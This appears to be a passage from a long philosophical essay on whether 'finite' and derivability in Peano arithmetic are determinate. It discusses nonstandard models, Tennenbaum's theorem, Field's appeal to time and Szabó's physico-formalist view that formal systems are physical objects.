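The most serious objection resembles Chow's point about unreasonable soundness. Suppose that mathematicians prove ¬Prov(S), the formula that supposedly expresses that PA does not derive S. If the formula carries no information about what PA derives, we should not be surprised if someone later derives S in PA. The blogger admitted that such a derivation would be surprising, but only because this kind of reasoning has led to accurate predictions so far, and said that the derivation would refute only an informal application of mathematics to PA. Like Stefan, the blogger therefore has a record of successful predictions but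 no explanation for them.

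## Whether "a finite number of steps" has a definite meaning

A derivation is a finite list of formulas, so the derivability thesis is only as definite as the word "finite". Supporters of PA with ¬Con(PA) can exploit this by saying that PA has a derivation of 0 = 1 too long for us to have checked. If PA is consistent, there is a structure in which all their axioms are true and something counts as this derivation. We would like to answer that no such derivation exists, however long, but it is surprisingly hard to explain what is wrong with the one in the structure without relying on the natural numbers.

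### A derivation with no ordinary length

We can show that there is such a structure in five steps.

1. If PA is consistent, it does not derive Con(PA), by Gödel's second theorem. So we can add ¬Con(PA) as an axiom without producing a contradiction, because a contradiction would give us a derivation of Con(PA) in PA.
2. By the completeness theorem, every consistent first-order theory has a model, which is an interpretation that makes all its axioms true. Let M be a model of PA with ¬Con(PA).
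3. ¬Con(PA) states that some number encodes a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA. So M contains an object, d, that satisfies the formula for "encodes a derivation of 0 = 1".
4. This object is not 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number. For each ordinary number n, PA derives that n does not encode a derivation of 0 = 1, and every theorem of PA is true in M.
5. The length of the supposed derivation, counted in symbols, is not an ordinary number either. There are only finitely many strings of any ordinary length, and they all have ordinary code numbers.

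Logicians call objects like d nonstandard numbers. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, explains how they are ordered. The model begins with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and d is larger than all of these. It has successors d + 1, d + 2, … and predecessors d − 1, d − 2, …, so it lies on a chain with no first or last member. The number d + d lies on a later chain, and half of d, rounded down if necessary, lies on an earlier one. Between any two chains there is another. In other ways d resembles an ordinary number. For example, it is either even or odd, and it leaves a remainder when divided by 7.

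PA's induction axioms don't exclude these extra objects, because they cover only properties that a formula of arithmetic can express, and no formula expresses "is an ordinary number" in M. If one did, it would be true of 0, and true of n + 1 whenever it was true of n, so by induction it would be true of d, which is not an ordinary number.

Adding more first-order axioms would not rule out nonstandard numbers, even if we took every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. We can add a new name, c, and the premises c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on without contradiction, because any derivation uses only finitely many of these premises, and c could name a number they don't exclude. So by the completeness theorem there is a model in which c names a nonstandard number.

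Nonstandard numbers can also serve as running times. If PA is consistent, a machine that searches for a contradiction in PA never halts, but the sentence "this machine halts" is true in M. As one of Yudkowsky's readers explained, the sentence means that some number encodes a run ending in a halt, and in M this number encodes a list of nonstandard length. Each entry follows from the one before by the machine's table, but no ordinary number of steps leads from the start to the halt. The sentence's truth in M therefore doesn't mean that anyone could run the machine for a nonstandard number of steps.

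### The dilemma

Someone who mistook the objects in M for the natural numbers would conclude that PA derives 0 = 1, and therefore every sentence. We would reply that d does not encode a real derivation, because its length is not finite. But a length is finite if it is one of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and they would say that d's length is one of those.

If we understand "and so on" well enough to exclude M, there is a fact about which lengths are finite, and it partly determines which sentences are derivable. This fact can't consist in the derivability of some sentence, so at least some mathematical truth comes before derivability. If we don't understand "and so on" that well, what a machine can derive may be indeterminate. In that case there would be no fact, even an unknown one, about whether PA derives 0 = 1.

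The philosopher Hartry Field acknowledged this consequence in an email discussion about Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A correspondent asked whether the conjecture would have to be true if someone proved that PA cannot decide it, since PA could verify any counterexample. Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, replied that it would if "finite" is determinate, but that otherwise the argument fails and "formally undecidable" becomes indeterminate too.

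The indeterminacy would affect some claims about derivability more than others. A derivation of ordinary length has a counterpart in every model of PA, so "PA derives 7 + 5 = 12" is true on any reading of "finite". But every claim of the form "PA does not derive A" is false in M. If our words don't exclude M, no such claim is definitely true.

The thesis is about everything that a machine could derive, so we need the general idea of a finite sequence to state it, even if the machine doesn't have that idea. A defender of the thesis might object that a machine can carry out derivations without understanding "finite" at all. A reader raised a similar point about *Accounting for Numbers* (2012), a post on the economist Steve Landsburg's blog, The Big Questions. Landsburg had argued that anyone who grasps logic grasps the idea of a proof, and therefore of a sequence, and so already knows a lot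 about numbers. The reader asked whether people really need to understand what a sequence is in order to think sequentially. They probably don't, and a machine certainly doesn't need to understand it to carry out derivations.

### What could make "finite" definite?

Most people, including most mathematicians, are confident that they know what "finite" means. Warren and Waxman (2016), in *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy*, ask what could explain this. They argue that if arithmetical sentences have definite truth values, either the world or the way we use mathematical language must explain why.

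They accept two constraints on an explanation. The first is that it can't rely essentially on abstract objects. A platonist can accept this and still believe in numbers, but can't explain why our word "finite" has a definite meaning by saying that the numbers themselves are definite. The second is that human beings have no non-computational powers, so a Turing machine could in principle simulate everything we do. A machine could then list the theorems of any theory of arithmetic contained in our practice. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, such a theory leaves some sentences undecided if it is consistent, however many axioms we add.

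Warren and Waxman ask what entitles us to treat arithmetic differently from set theory. They note that many people take the independence of the continuum hypothesis as a sign that it has no truth value, while hardly anyone draws this conclusion about the sentence that Rosser constructed for PA. They don't themselves infer indeterminacy just from the existence of undecided sentences.

### Second-order axioms

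In *Logical Pinpointing*, Yudkowsky (2012) imagines explaining numbers to a logician who has never heard of them. The logician keeps finding unwanted structures that fit the description so far, such as one where two numbers are each other's successors. To exclude extra chains of numbers, they adopt the second-order axiom of induction. This axiom applies to any collection of numbers, so only interpretations with the structure of the ordinary numbers remain. Yudkowsky concludes that studying the numbers is equivalent to studying what follows from these axioms.

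Landsburg objected that what "follows" from second-order axioms is no longer a mechanical matter. He went too far in saying that no computer can check second-order proofs, because one can once someone has fixed the rules. But no fixed set of mechanical rules yields everything that follows from the axioms, since what follows includes every truth of arithmetic and no arithmetical falsehood. Even if second-order axioms explain what "finite" means, they rely on a kind of consequence that goes beyond what any machine can derive, so a defender of the derivability thesis can't use them.

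Landsburg also pointed out that the proof that all interpretations have the same structure relies on set theory. The proof works only if "any collection" means every collection of the objects in question. If the phrase covered only the collections that a formula can define, nonstandard models would fit the axioms again. So we have to explain how "any collection" gets its definite meaning, which Warren and Waxman think is no easier. Landsburg's own solution is platonism. He holds that numbers are "just out there" and that our intuition has direct access to them.

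Another approach, developed by Vann McGee, Charles Parsons and Shaughan Lavine, keeps first-order induction but treats it as open-ended. We commit to induction for any property we might learn to express, as well as those we can express now. If two people each allow the other's word "number" in their own induction axioms, they can prove that their numbers match. This is a good reason to think they understand each other, but it doesn't show that they both mean the ordinary numbers, because their numbers would also match if they both had M in mind. Critics add that open-ended induction amounts to a fragment of second-order logic, and it is hard to see how it could succeed when full second-order logic fails.

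### Tennenbaum's theorem

Another answer appeals to computation, which should suit a defender of the derivability thesis. By Tennenbaum's theorem, the only countable model of PA with computable arithmetical operations is the standard model, which contains just the ordinary numbers (Hermes and Kirst, 2024, *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*). "Countable" means that we can label the model's objects with ordinary numbers. Addition is computable if, for some choice of labels, a machine can find the label of a + b from the labels of a and b.

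A proof by contradiction shows why no nonstandard model has computable addition. Suppose that one does.

1. Number the Turing machines, and let pₙ be the nth prime. PA derives that for every k there is a number with the following property: for each n up to k, pₙ divides it exactly if machine n halts with the answer 0 within k steps. This is true in our model even for a nonstandard k. Choose such a k, and let c be a number with the property.
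2. If machine n really halts with the answer 0, it does so after an ordinary number of steps, which is less than k, so pₙ divides c. If it really halts with the answer 1, pₙ does not divide c.
3. Since addition is computable, a machine can find out whether pₙ divides c. It searches for an object q and a remainder r smaller than pₙ such that pₙ copies of q, plus r, add up to c. It then checks whether r is 0.
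4. So there is a machine T that says "yes" for every machine that halts with the answer 0 and "no" for every machine that halts with the answer 1. But we can build a machine that runs T on its own description, then answers 1 if T says "yes" and 0 if T says "no". T is wrong about this machine, so there is no such T.

Several philosophers, including Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten, have used Tennenbaum's theorem to explain how we single out the standard model. We learn as children to compute sums, so addition as we understand it must be computable. We also take PA to be true of the numbers. By the theorem, the numbers we have in mind must then be the standard ones.

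Button and Smith accept that this argument is sound in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, but deny that it would help anyone worried about nonstandard models. They imagine a sceptic, Thoralf, who asks what "computable" means. We would have to say that a machine can find the answer in a finite number of steps, but Thoralf's worry was that "finite" has no definite meaning. The Big Questions' *That Does Not Compute* (2012) retells the argument as a short dialogue that goes from "computation" to "finite" to "standard number" and back to "computation".

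Button and Smith compare Tennenbaum's theorem with a much easier one, that a model of PA is standard if each of its numbers has only finitely many predecessors. Nobody would expect the easier theorem to reassure Thoralf, and they argue that Tennenbaum's theorem is no more reassuring.

Halbach and Horsten anticipated part of this objection. They wanted "computable" to refer to our practical ability to manipulate signs, not to a theoretical notion that already presupposes the numbers. Button and Smith reply that our practical ability extends only to fairly small numbers. To go further, we must consider what we could compute "in principle", that is, given any finite amount of time.

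Thoralf's worry differs from the sceptical problem that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Kripke's sceptic asks why, given how I have used "plus" so far, I shouldn't answer 5 to some large sum I have never done. Thoralf doesn't question the answer to any particular sum. Each such sum has the same answer in nonstandard models of PA as in the standard one, and in some nonstandard models exactly the same sentences of arithmetic are true as in the standard one.

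Button and Smith don't think Thoralf's argument succeeds, either. He uses model theory to argue that our mathematical words lack a definite meaning, but he needs those words to have one to describe nonstandard models. He can avoid this by saying he is only drawing out the consequences of what platonists believe. But then he is asking the much more general question of how people can refer to abstract objects at all, which has nothing in particular to do with models of PA.

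### Using time to define "finite"

Field's proposal is to look for something in the physical world that has the structure of the natural numbers. As Warren and Waxman describe it, he considers sets of events that have an earliest and a latest member and in which any two members occur at least one second apart. He then makes two assumptions about time:

- Time is infinite in extent, so there is no finite limit on the size of these sets.
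- Time is Archimedean, which means here that each of these sets has only finitely many members.

If both assumptions are true, there are finitely many Fs exactly if we can pair each F with a different event in some set of this kind. So if "event", "earlier" and "one second apart" have definite meanings, so does "finitely many". We can then exclude nonstandard numbers by adding an axiom that every number has only finitely many predecessors.

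The logician Torkel Franzen thought Field's argument could not persuade anyone who had doubts about "finite". *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field* (Franzen 1998) grants that we can refer to events definitely. But Field's assumptions about time use the word "finite", and "finitely many events" is no more definite than "finitely many numbers". Someone with a nonstandard understanding of "finite" could accept everything Field says and keep that understanding.

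Field agreed that he would not persuade people who already believe that "finite" is indeterminate. He was writing for the much larger group who think it is determinate but are puzzled about how it could be, given that our practice determines what we mean and that everything we accept about "finite" has nonstandard models. Franzen then asked what physics contributed if these readers already took "finite" to be definite.

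I think Franzen's question has a partial answer, but it depends on Field's assumption about time. If that assumption is true, the events themselves rule out nonstandard interpretations, whether or not we can convince a sceptic that they do.

The drawback is that the meaning of "PA is consistent" now depends on cosmology. If time comes to an end, Field's explanation fails, and he says we would have to learn to live with a radically indeterminate notion of finiteness. Parsons objects that the events in question belong to a sophisticated physical theory that people developed together with its mathematics, so it is unclear why our physical concepts should be more definite than our mathematical ones. Field has some sympathy with this, but says he knows no other way to make the notion of finiteness determinate.

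### Accepting indeterminacy

Warren and Waxman conclude that none of these answers clearly works and that their argument for indeterminacy may be sound. In *Arithmetic is Determinate*, Goodsell (2021) replies by using a logic that combines possibility and necessity with plural expressions such as "some things" to prove that arithmetic is determinate. But a sceptic about "any collection" will probably have similar doubts about "any things", and so may not be persuaded.

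The logician Joel David Hamkins is more willing to give up a definite notion of the finite. He believes there are many universes of set theory, none of them privileged, and has asked whether we are right to think we have an absolute concept of the finite. In *Satisfaction Is Not Absolute*, Hamkins and Yang (2025) prove that if ZFC is consistent, it has two models with the same natural numbers, addition and multiplication, but with some sentence of arithmetic that is true in one and false in the other. They conclude that believing every arithmetical sentence is definitely true or false is a further commitment, beyond believing in a definite structure of numbers.

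The two models assign the same truth value to every sentence of ordinary finite length. The numbers they share include nonstandard ones, and the "sentence" on which they differ has a nonstandard length, so nobody could write it down. A person who is confident about which numbers are the ordinary ones can therefore dismiss the example.

*A Potentialist Conception of Ultrafinitism* (Hamkins 2025) treats models of arithmetic as stages, where the numbers of one model can be just the beginning of the numbers of a taller one. This matters for derivability because any model of PA in which PA is consistent has a taller extension in which PA derives 0 = 1. If no model is privileged, "PA is consistent" can be true at one stage and false at a later one.

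Chow (2017), in *Hamkins's multiverse and ultrafinitism*, argues that this position undermines itself because nobody has a clear idea of a well-formed formula before having a clear idea of a natural number. If theorems about first-order logic made us doubt that we know what the numbers are, we would also have to doubt that we know what those theorems state. In an earlier post, he also argues that every nonstandard model begins with the ordinary numbers and is more complicated than they are, so we can't picture one without picturing them first.

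Chow's argument is a persuasive defence of the ordinary natural numbers, but it does not support the derivability thesis. If he is right, people need to understand the natural numbers before they can understand what a formula or a derivation is.

### If the machine is a device

Nonstandard derivations seem less of a problem if the machine is a physical device, because nobody will ever find one on a screen or a sheet of paper. Whether an actual device ever prints a given formula is a question about events, and it can have a definite answer even if "finite" has no definite meaning in general. But very few sentences are true if truth requires that an actual device print them.

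The possible-device reading includes many more, but we have to specify how long a device may run. Button and Smith discuss a similar suggestion, that the finite numbers are those we can write down as rows of strokes. People have written down only a few such rows, and "could write down in principle" again means "could write down in some finite time".

If the laws of nature limit how long a derivation can be, that limit could replace the word "finite" in the definition of "derivable". The definition would then have a definite meaning, but a rule of inference could lead from derivable sentences to one that isn't derivable. For example, a device might have enough room to derive φ and (φ → ψ) separately, but not to derive ψ. If truth is derivability, modus ponens would then lead from two truths to something that isn't true.

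If there is no such limit, the possible-device reading needs something like Field's assumptions. Suppose time had the structure of M, with moments that come after every ordinary number of seconds. A device searching for a contradiction in PA could follow its table at every tick and still print 0 = 1 at a nonstandard tick, even if PA is consistent. To rule this out, we have to assume that only finitely many ticks separate the start of a run from any later moment.

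In a later paper, Warren and Waxman argue that even a device that could complete an infinite search would not explain why arithmetic is determinate. Such a device might spend half a second checking whether 0 encodes a derivation of 0 = 1, a quarter of a second checking 1, and so on, finishing the whole search within a second. One difficulty is that its result would show whether PA is consistent only if it had checked all the ordinary numbers and no others, and we would need to know which numbers those are to describe what it had done.

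## The formal system as a physical machine

Szabó takes "machine" in the derivability thesis as literally as possible. He holds that the device is the formal system, whereas most formalists treat a device as a means of finding out what a formal system derives. He introduced this view as "a radical thesis" in *Formal Systems as Physical Objects* (2003) and now calls it physico-formalism. On this view, a formal system consists of physical marks and the physical processes that produce new marks from old ones. The marks may be ink on paper, patterns of activity in a brain or charges in a computer. "Σ ⊢ A" then states a fact about that physical system, much as "copper conducts electricity" states a fact about copper.

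### Physicalism, empiricism and formalism

Szabó, in *Meaning, Truth, and Physics* (2017), starts from three doctrines:

- Physicalism: everything is physical, and the physical facts necessitate all the others.
- Empiricism: people can get genuine information about the world only through experience.
- Formalism: logic and mathematics consist of statements about manipulating meaningless symbols.

He doesn't argue for these doctrines, but he thinks physicalism leads to the other two. If there are no abstract or mental things, then the objects that platonists and intuitionists take mathematics to be about don't exist, and formalism seems to be the only option left.

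Many physicalists would disagree. Vinding (2018) gives two examples in *The Nature of Mathematics Given Physicalism*, a bachelor's thesis from Copenhagen. The philosopher Galen Strawson counts conscious experience as physical, so a physicalist of his kind could agree with Brouwer that mathematics is a mental activity. John Bigelow holds that mathematics is the theory of universals, such as properties and relations, and that these exist in the physical world. Vinding adds that Szabó's main claim doesn't depend on denying the mental. A formal system could be a physical object whether or not thoughts are physical too.

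Szabó (2023), in *Physicalism Without the Idols of Mathematics*, assumes only a stronger form of physicalism, on which nothing exists except particular physical objects. This rules out Bigelow's universals. Szabó has one premise instead of three, but a platonist has no reason to accept it. He says the article supports physicalism only by showing how much a physicalist can account for, so the view depends on how well it explains what people know and do with mathematics.

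Szabó's formalism also covers logic. A deductivist leaves words like "number" uninterpreted but gives "not" and "if … then" their usual meanings. For Szabó, ¬ and → are as meaningless as the e and p of the group system, and a derivation is a sequence of strings that fit certain patterns, not a way of getting from truths to other truths.

People sometimes confuse this with the view of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought that mathematics describes ordinary physical things. For Mill, a² + b² = c² is a general truth about physical triangles. For Szabó, the formula expresses nothing, but "{Euclidean} ⊢ a² + b² = c²" is true of the marks and processes that make up a system for Euclidean geometry. That statement would still be true if surveyors discovered that physical triangles don't satisfy Pythagoras's theorem.

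### The laptop and the disc

The main argument starts with Szabó's laptop, which runs a program from a disc to list the theorems of a formal system. The program is just a physical state of the disc's surface, so whether the laptop ever prints a given formula A is an objective physical fact. We can learn this fact only from experience, as we do the result of a chemical reaction.

A platonist can accept all this and add that the laptop merely represents an abstract formal system. On this view, if A is a theorem and the laptop doesn't print it, the laptop represents the system badly.

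Szabó replies by asking how anyone knows that A is a theorem of the abstract system. The usual answer is that people can work through the derivation in their heads. For a physicalist, this means observing what a brain does. Brains make mistakes, so people prefer to use a brain with a hand, pen and paper. They might also run the program on a second computer, and conclude that the laptop works properly if the second computer prints A too. But the second computer is just another device, and Szabó sees no grounds for singling out any of these devices as "the right one".

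We have grounds for trusting some devices more than others. If the laptop prints 7 + 5 = 13, we can go through the printed proof until we find a line that is not an axiom and does not follow by a rule. This check is also a physical process, but each step is much simpler than the laptop's whole run, and other people can repeat the check. The checker can still make mistakes, so Szabó is right that we only ever compare the laptop with other physical things.

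This is a convincing account of how we learn about derivations, but platonists can accept it. In a passage that Szabó quotes, the quantum computing theorists David Deutsch, Artur Ekert and Rossella Lupacchini agree that we glimpse abstract mathematics only through physical objects, such as computers and brains, but hold that numbers and groups exist independently of the laws of physics. On their view, our knowledge of mathematics depends on physics but mathematical truth does not. To reach physico-formalism, Szabó needs the separate claim that no abstract system exists for the devices to represent.

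In *Some Remarks on the Physicalist Account of Mathematics*, Csatári (2011) argues that the view is implausible, mainly because of mathematical practice and the uniqueness of formal systems. The problem with uniqueness is that mathematicians talk about PA as one system, but many devices can derive its theorems. If each device is a formal system, two people who prove the same theorem in different notebooks have discovered facts about different objects. Szabó accepts that there are many systems and says they can be similar, as other physical objects can.

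One objection is that mathematicians rarely write formal derivations. Vinding notes that Archimedes, Newton and Euler worked before modern formal systems existed, and that the Fields medallist William Thurston emphasised diagrams, mental models and ordinary language. Vinding replies by distinguishing what mathematicians do from what they study. Euler never thought of his results as strings of symbols, but later mathematicians could formalise them. Thurston himself said that "the theory of formal patterns" came closest to a definition of mathematics.

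This reply works better for an abstract formal system than for a physical one. If nobody in Euler's day had built or written down a formal system for his results, it is unclear which physical object he was studying. The possible-device reading, which Szabó suggested in 2012, accounts for Euler better than the version in the 2023 paper, because it allows him to have been right about which derivations the laws of nature allow. In the 2023 paper, Szabó emphasizes physically existing systems more and says that a theory can be about a formal system only if that system exists.

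### Deduction as a kind of induction

If "Σ ⊢ A" is a physical fact, people know it the way they know other physical facts. Szabó accepts this and holds that mathematical truths are synthetic (they have factual content and are not true just because of what words mean) and a posteriori (people can know them only through experience). He also takes them to be fallible and no more necessary than the laws of nature.

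Logicians usually distinguish deduction from induction. In a valid deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, while in induction people generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones and may be wrong. In the 2003 paper, Szabó describes deduction as "a particular case of induction". He says that when we reason our way to a truth, we observe the outcome of an experiment on a brain or some other physical system.

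A reader who works through the nine-line derivation of p(e, p(e, e)) = e observes one run of a physical process. The reader then expects the process to turn out the same way tomorrow, or in someone else's brain. On Szabó's view, this expectation is an inductive generalisation.

A reader can generalise this confidently from one run because of long experience with symbols that stay the same while people work with them. Similarly, a chemist who carefully measures the melting point of one pure sample of a new compound will expect other pure samples to melt at the same temperature, because long experience has shown how uniform compounds are.

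A more serious difficulty is that the reader has to infer something from the observation. Suppose the reader sees line 9 appear on a screen and concludes that other devices will print it too. If all reasoning consists in observing an experiment, then in drawing this conclusion the reader observes their own brain. They then have to draw a conclusion from that observation, and so on, like Achilles adding premise after premise to his notebook for the Tortoise. The regress stops if at some point the reader draws a conclusion without first observing themselves do it. Szabó can accept this, because drawing a conclusion is a physical process too, but then not all reasoning consists in observing an experiment.

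Szabó extends the same account to the metatheory. To reason about a formal system L, people use another formal system M, which is also a physical object and must correlate with L. A proof in M that L never prints some string is then a prediction about L, as fallible as any other prediction in physics.

Szabó answers the objection that the metatheory needs infinitely many abstract types by treating a type as a physical object in M and its tokens as physical objects in L. He adds that a general law doesn't need infinitely many instances. Newton's law of gravity covers all bodies, however many there are, and physicists can accept it without believing that there are infinitely many. Szabó wants physical evidence for any claim that L or M contains infinitely many formulas, and he thinks that both are probably finite.

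Szabó's position resembles that of Stefan, Chow's imaginary strict formalist, but Szabó can explain why mathematicians' predictions about symbols are so reliable. People have long selected and adjusted their metatheories, keeping the ones that predict well.

That explains why we have reliable ways of reasoning about formal systems in general. It is less convincing for Chow's system Z, whose theorems are just strings of 0s. A reader new to Z can prove that it never produces 1. Szabó would say that the reader relies on experience with similar systems, but no other system appears in the proof, and testing a thousand of them wouldn't make it more convincing.

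### Why mathematics seems certain

The British empiricist A. J. Ayer described a dilemma for empiricism. Empiricists hold that no claim with factual content is necessary or certain, but the truths of mathematics seem to be both. So they must either deny that these truths are necessary, and explain why everyone thinks they are, or deny that they have factual content, and explain how they can still be true, useful and surprising. Szabó denies that they are necessary. He takes mathematical truths to be facts about physical systems, so he can easily explain how they can be useful and surprising.

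He explains the appearance of necessity by comparing formal systems to clockwork. Formal systems are usually simple, stable physical systems, so people come to think that they could not behave differently. He argues that knowledge of them seems a priori (independent of experience) because nobody has to look beyond the formal system itself. A person who works out a sum in a dark room doesn't notice that they are observing something physical.

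The second explanation is plausible, and it fits how people treat long computer proofs. Nobody could carry out the Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in their head. People believe it is a correct derivation because a computer has checked it, and hardly anyone would deny that this belief depends on experience.

The comparison with clockwork explains why we are confident about derivations, but not why it seems impossible for them to turn out differently. Good clocks are very reliable, yet we can easily imagine one running slow. If a calculator gives 13 for 7 + 5, we can easily imagine that it has a fault, but we find it hard to imagine that it applied the usual rules correctly at every step and still gave 13.

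Szabó also uses the example of breaking a long stick. Everyone is sure that the result will be a shorter stick, and he says we know this from experience. He thinks it is at least as certain as the inference from Euclid's axioms to the height theorem, which states that the square of the height of a right triangle, measured from the hypotenuse, equals the product of the two parts into which it divides the hypotenuse. But part of our certainty about the stick may come from mathematics. If the lengths of the pieces add up to the length of the whole, each piece must be shorter than the whole. Experience teaches us that sticks don't stretch when they break, and this is the part we can easily imagine being false.

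Szabó could reply that what people can imagine is a poor guide to what is possible. For centuries, hardly anyone could imagine that Euclid's geometry might be false of physical space. This is a good reason for caution, but the discovery of other geometries raised doubts about whether Euclid's axioms are true, not about which theorems follow from them.

Vinding defends Szabó differently, by questioning whether mathematics seems so certain. In 1799 Carl Friedrich Gauss published a proof of the fundamental theorem of algebra that stayed incomplete until Alexander Ostrowski filled the gap in 1920. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood showed it was wrong eleven years later. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in June 1993, learned within about two months that it had a gap, and published a complete version in 1995. Vinding also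 cites an estimate that half of all published proofs contain errors.

Some people would say that a faulty proof was never mathematical knowledge, and that genuine mathematical knowledge is certain. Vinding answers that physicists could make their subject certain in the same way, by refusing to count their mistakes as physics.

These examples are good evidence that mathematicians are fallible, but not that mathematical truths could have been otherwise. Someone may be unsure whether a twenty-digit number is prime and still be right to think that if it isn't, it couldn't have been. Kempe mistook his argument for a proof, but that doesn't suggest that a correct proof could have failed to be one. To show that mathematical truths are not necessary, Szabó has to rely on his claim that a formal system is only a physical object.

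### Frege's objection about applications

Frege thought that formalists couldn't explain why arithmetic is useful. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on formalism, he wrote that applicability alone "elevates arithmetic from a game to the rank of a science". Engineers use arithmetic, not chess positions, to work out how much steel a bridge needs. People also use it to count sheep, subatomic particles and the dimensions of a space. If the symbols have no meaning, it is hard to see how we could learn anything about such different things by moving them around.

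Carnap agreed that a system for arithmetic alone is not enough. Suppose that Charles and Peter are in this room and no one else is. It should follow that there are two people in the room, but a system for pure arithmetic can't derive this, because it has no formulas about people or rooms. Carnap therefore wanted one language for mathematics and everything else, with sentences that link numerals to things. For 2, the linking sentence might be:

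The number of Fs is 2 if and only if there are different things, x and y, that are F, and nothing else is F.

If we substitute "person in this room" for F and add that Charles and Peter are different people, the system can derive that the number of people in the room is 2, and a machine could carry out every step.

However, Carnap's principle of tolerance also permits harmful linking sentences, such as the rules that swap 0 and 1. We could trust the usual linking sentences if we knew that mathematics is conservative. This means that if neither the premises nor the conclusion mentions numbers, any conclusion we can reach using mathematics already follows from the premises by logic.

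For example, suppose there are exactly two people in the kitchen and two in the hall, and nobody is in both. By adding 2 and 2, we learn that there are four people altogether. We could also state the premises and the conclusion using only "there is", "different from" and "nothing else", and derive the conclusion by logic. That takes more effort, so arithmetic is just a shortcut here. In the encyclopedia entry, Alan Weir argues that formalists need the claim that mathematics is conservative to be true, not just derivable in some system.

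Szabó rejects part of Carnap's example, saying that whether the sentence about two people follows from the sentence about Charles and Peter depends on what Charles, Peter and rooms are like in reality, not on logical necessity. This is plausible for some uses of arithmetic. Two raindrops on a window can run together, so we can't use 1 + 1 = 2 to predict how many drops there will be in a minute. But if Charles and Peter are different people and are the only people in the room now, then there are two people in the room, whatever we might discover about people or rooms.

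In 1980 Hartry Field tried to restate physics without numbers. If he succeeded, physicists could in principle do without arithmetic, and its usefulness would be less mysterious. Szabó thinks physics would still contain mathematics, because he considers every derivation a mathematical fact, even if all its symbols are physical terms.

### The gun and the computer

Szabó's main answer to Frege is that formulas can acquire a meaning, but only as part of a physical theory. He takes the idea from Gödel's formulas Prf(m, n), which describe which numbers encode which derivations. PA derives the correct formulas and the negations of the incorrect ones. Szabó thinks the formulas represent facts about derivations because what PA derives matches those facts.

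He applies the same idea to the physical world. Take a family of possible states of affairs a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and a family of formulas A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. According to Szabó, each formula means the corresponding state of affairs if the following holds for every n:

- If aₙ is the case, then Σ ⊢ Aₙ.
- If aₙ is not the case, then Σ ⊢ ¬Aₙ.

The condition covers a whole family because single matches are too easy to find. Vienna is on the Danube, and PA derives 2 + 2 = 4, but the formula doesn't mean that Vienna is on the Danube. Since Szabó takes "Σ ⊢ Aₙ" to be a physical fact, the condition describes a correlation between two parts of the physical world, the formal system and whatever the theory is about.

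Unfortunately, we can produce a correlation between almost any two lists of facts if we are free to choose which ones to pair. Szabó uses the example of a gun and a computer to show why this doesn't count. The gun fires at a plate from randomly chosen angles between 0 and 90 degrees. At the same time, someone enters random angles into the computer, which uses the laws of physics to calculate whether a bullet fired at that angle will land in the plate. In Szabó's example, both lists contain the same nine angles in different orders. He gives three tables, which pair the shots with the computer's answers in different ways. Here they are combined, with each of the computer's answers next to the angle it was calculating:

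| Gun's angle | Result | Answer at the same time | Answer in an invented pairing | Answer for the same angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.23 | miss | 30.78: yes | 11.32: no | 88.23: no |
| 79.56 | miss | 11.32: no | 79.56: no | 79.56: no |
| 30.78 | hit | 79.56: no | 30.78: yes | 30.78: yes |
| 11.32 | miss | 28.77: yes | 88.23: no | 11.32: no |
| 28.77 | hit | 88.23: no | 28.77: yes | 28.77: yes |
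| 29.02 | hit | 62.25: no | 34.21: yes | 29.02: yes |
| 62.25 | miss | 34.21: yes | 62.25: no | 62.25: no |
| 36.54 | hit | 29.02: yes | 29.02: yes | 36.54: yes |
| 34.21 | hit | 36.54: yes | 36.54: yes | 34.21: yes |

If we pair each shot with the answer the computer gave at the same time, only three of the nine pairs agree. Happening at the same time is a real physical relation, but it doesn't produce a correlation here because the computer was working on a different angle each time.

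All nine pairs agree in the invented pairing, but anyone who has seen the results can arrange this. With five hits and five yeses, and four misses and four noes, there are 5! × 4! = 2,880 ways to pair the shots with the answers so that they all agree. A computer that gave five yeses and four noes in random order would do just as well. The invented pairing also doesn't help anyone predict a tenth shot, because they would have to know whether it hits before choosing an answer to pair with it.

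When we pair the shots and answers by angle, all nine pairs agree again. This time, we can decide which answer goes with which shot before anyone fires the gun, so the agreement is evidence that the computer makes correct predictions. Szabó concludes that a "yes" from the computer means a hit only if the pairing has a physical basis.

Szabó doesn't say much about what that physical basis is when we pair by angle. The gun's angle is the tilt of a barrel, and the computer's is a series of typed digits. They are the same angle only if the digits "28.77" already stand for a certain tilt, and this is the kind of meaning he wants to explain. A sensor that sent the gun's angle to the computer would connect the two physically, and so would a person who read the angle off a scale and typed it in. But in Szabó's example the two angles are chosen independently. The example gives a good reason to reject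 invented pairings, but leaves it less clear what makes a pairing real.

### How formulas come to fit the world

Szabó holds, following the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, that every correlation in the physical world has a causal explanation. Either one thing affects the other, or they have a common cause. The computer's answers don't affect the bullets, so the two must have a common cause, which lies in the long process by which people observed moving bodies, worked out laws of motion and wrote a program that uses them. We call this process learning from experience. Szabó concludes that formulas can't carry information about the world without such learning, and this is his argument that physicalism leads to empiricism.

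Szabó uses the same process to explain why mathematics is useful in physics. Mathematics alone doesn't predict anything. Physicists combine it with physical axioms and adjust these axioms until the theorems fit what they observe. Szabó compares them to a computer user who changes the mouse settings and at first moves the pointer to the wrong places, but soon learns by trial and error which hand movements to make. The settings don't have to resemble anything on the screen. Similarly, kitchen units from a department store can fit a kitchen even though the rules for combining them contain no information about its shape.

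Vinding adds that mathematics is not equally useful everywhere. The mathematician Israel Gelfand, who worked on both physics and biology, spoke of its "unreasonable ineffectiveness" in biology. Even in physics, people have to choose the right mathematics. Classical mechanics uses Euclidean geometry, and general relativity uses a different one. Vinding also cites the historian Jesper Lützen, who argues that since antiquity, physics has influenced which mathematics people develop. If people developed much of mathematics for physics, its suitability for physics is less surprising.

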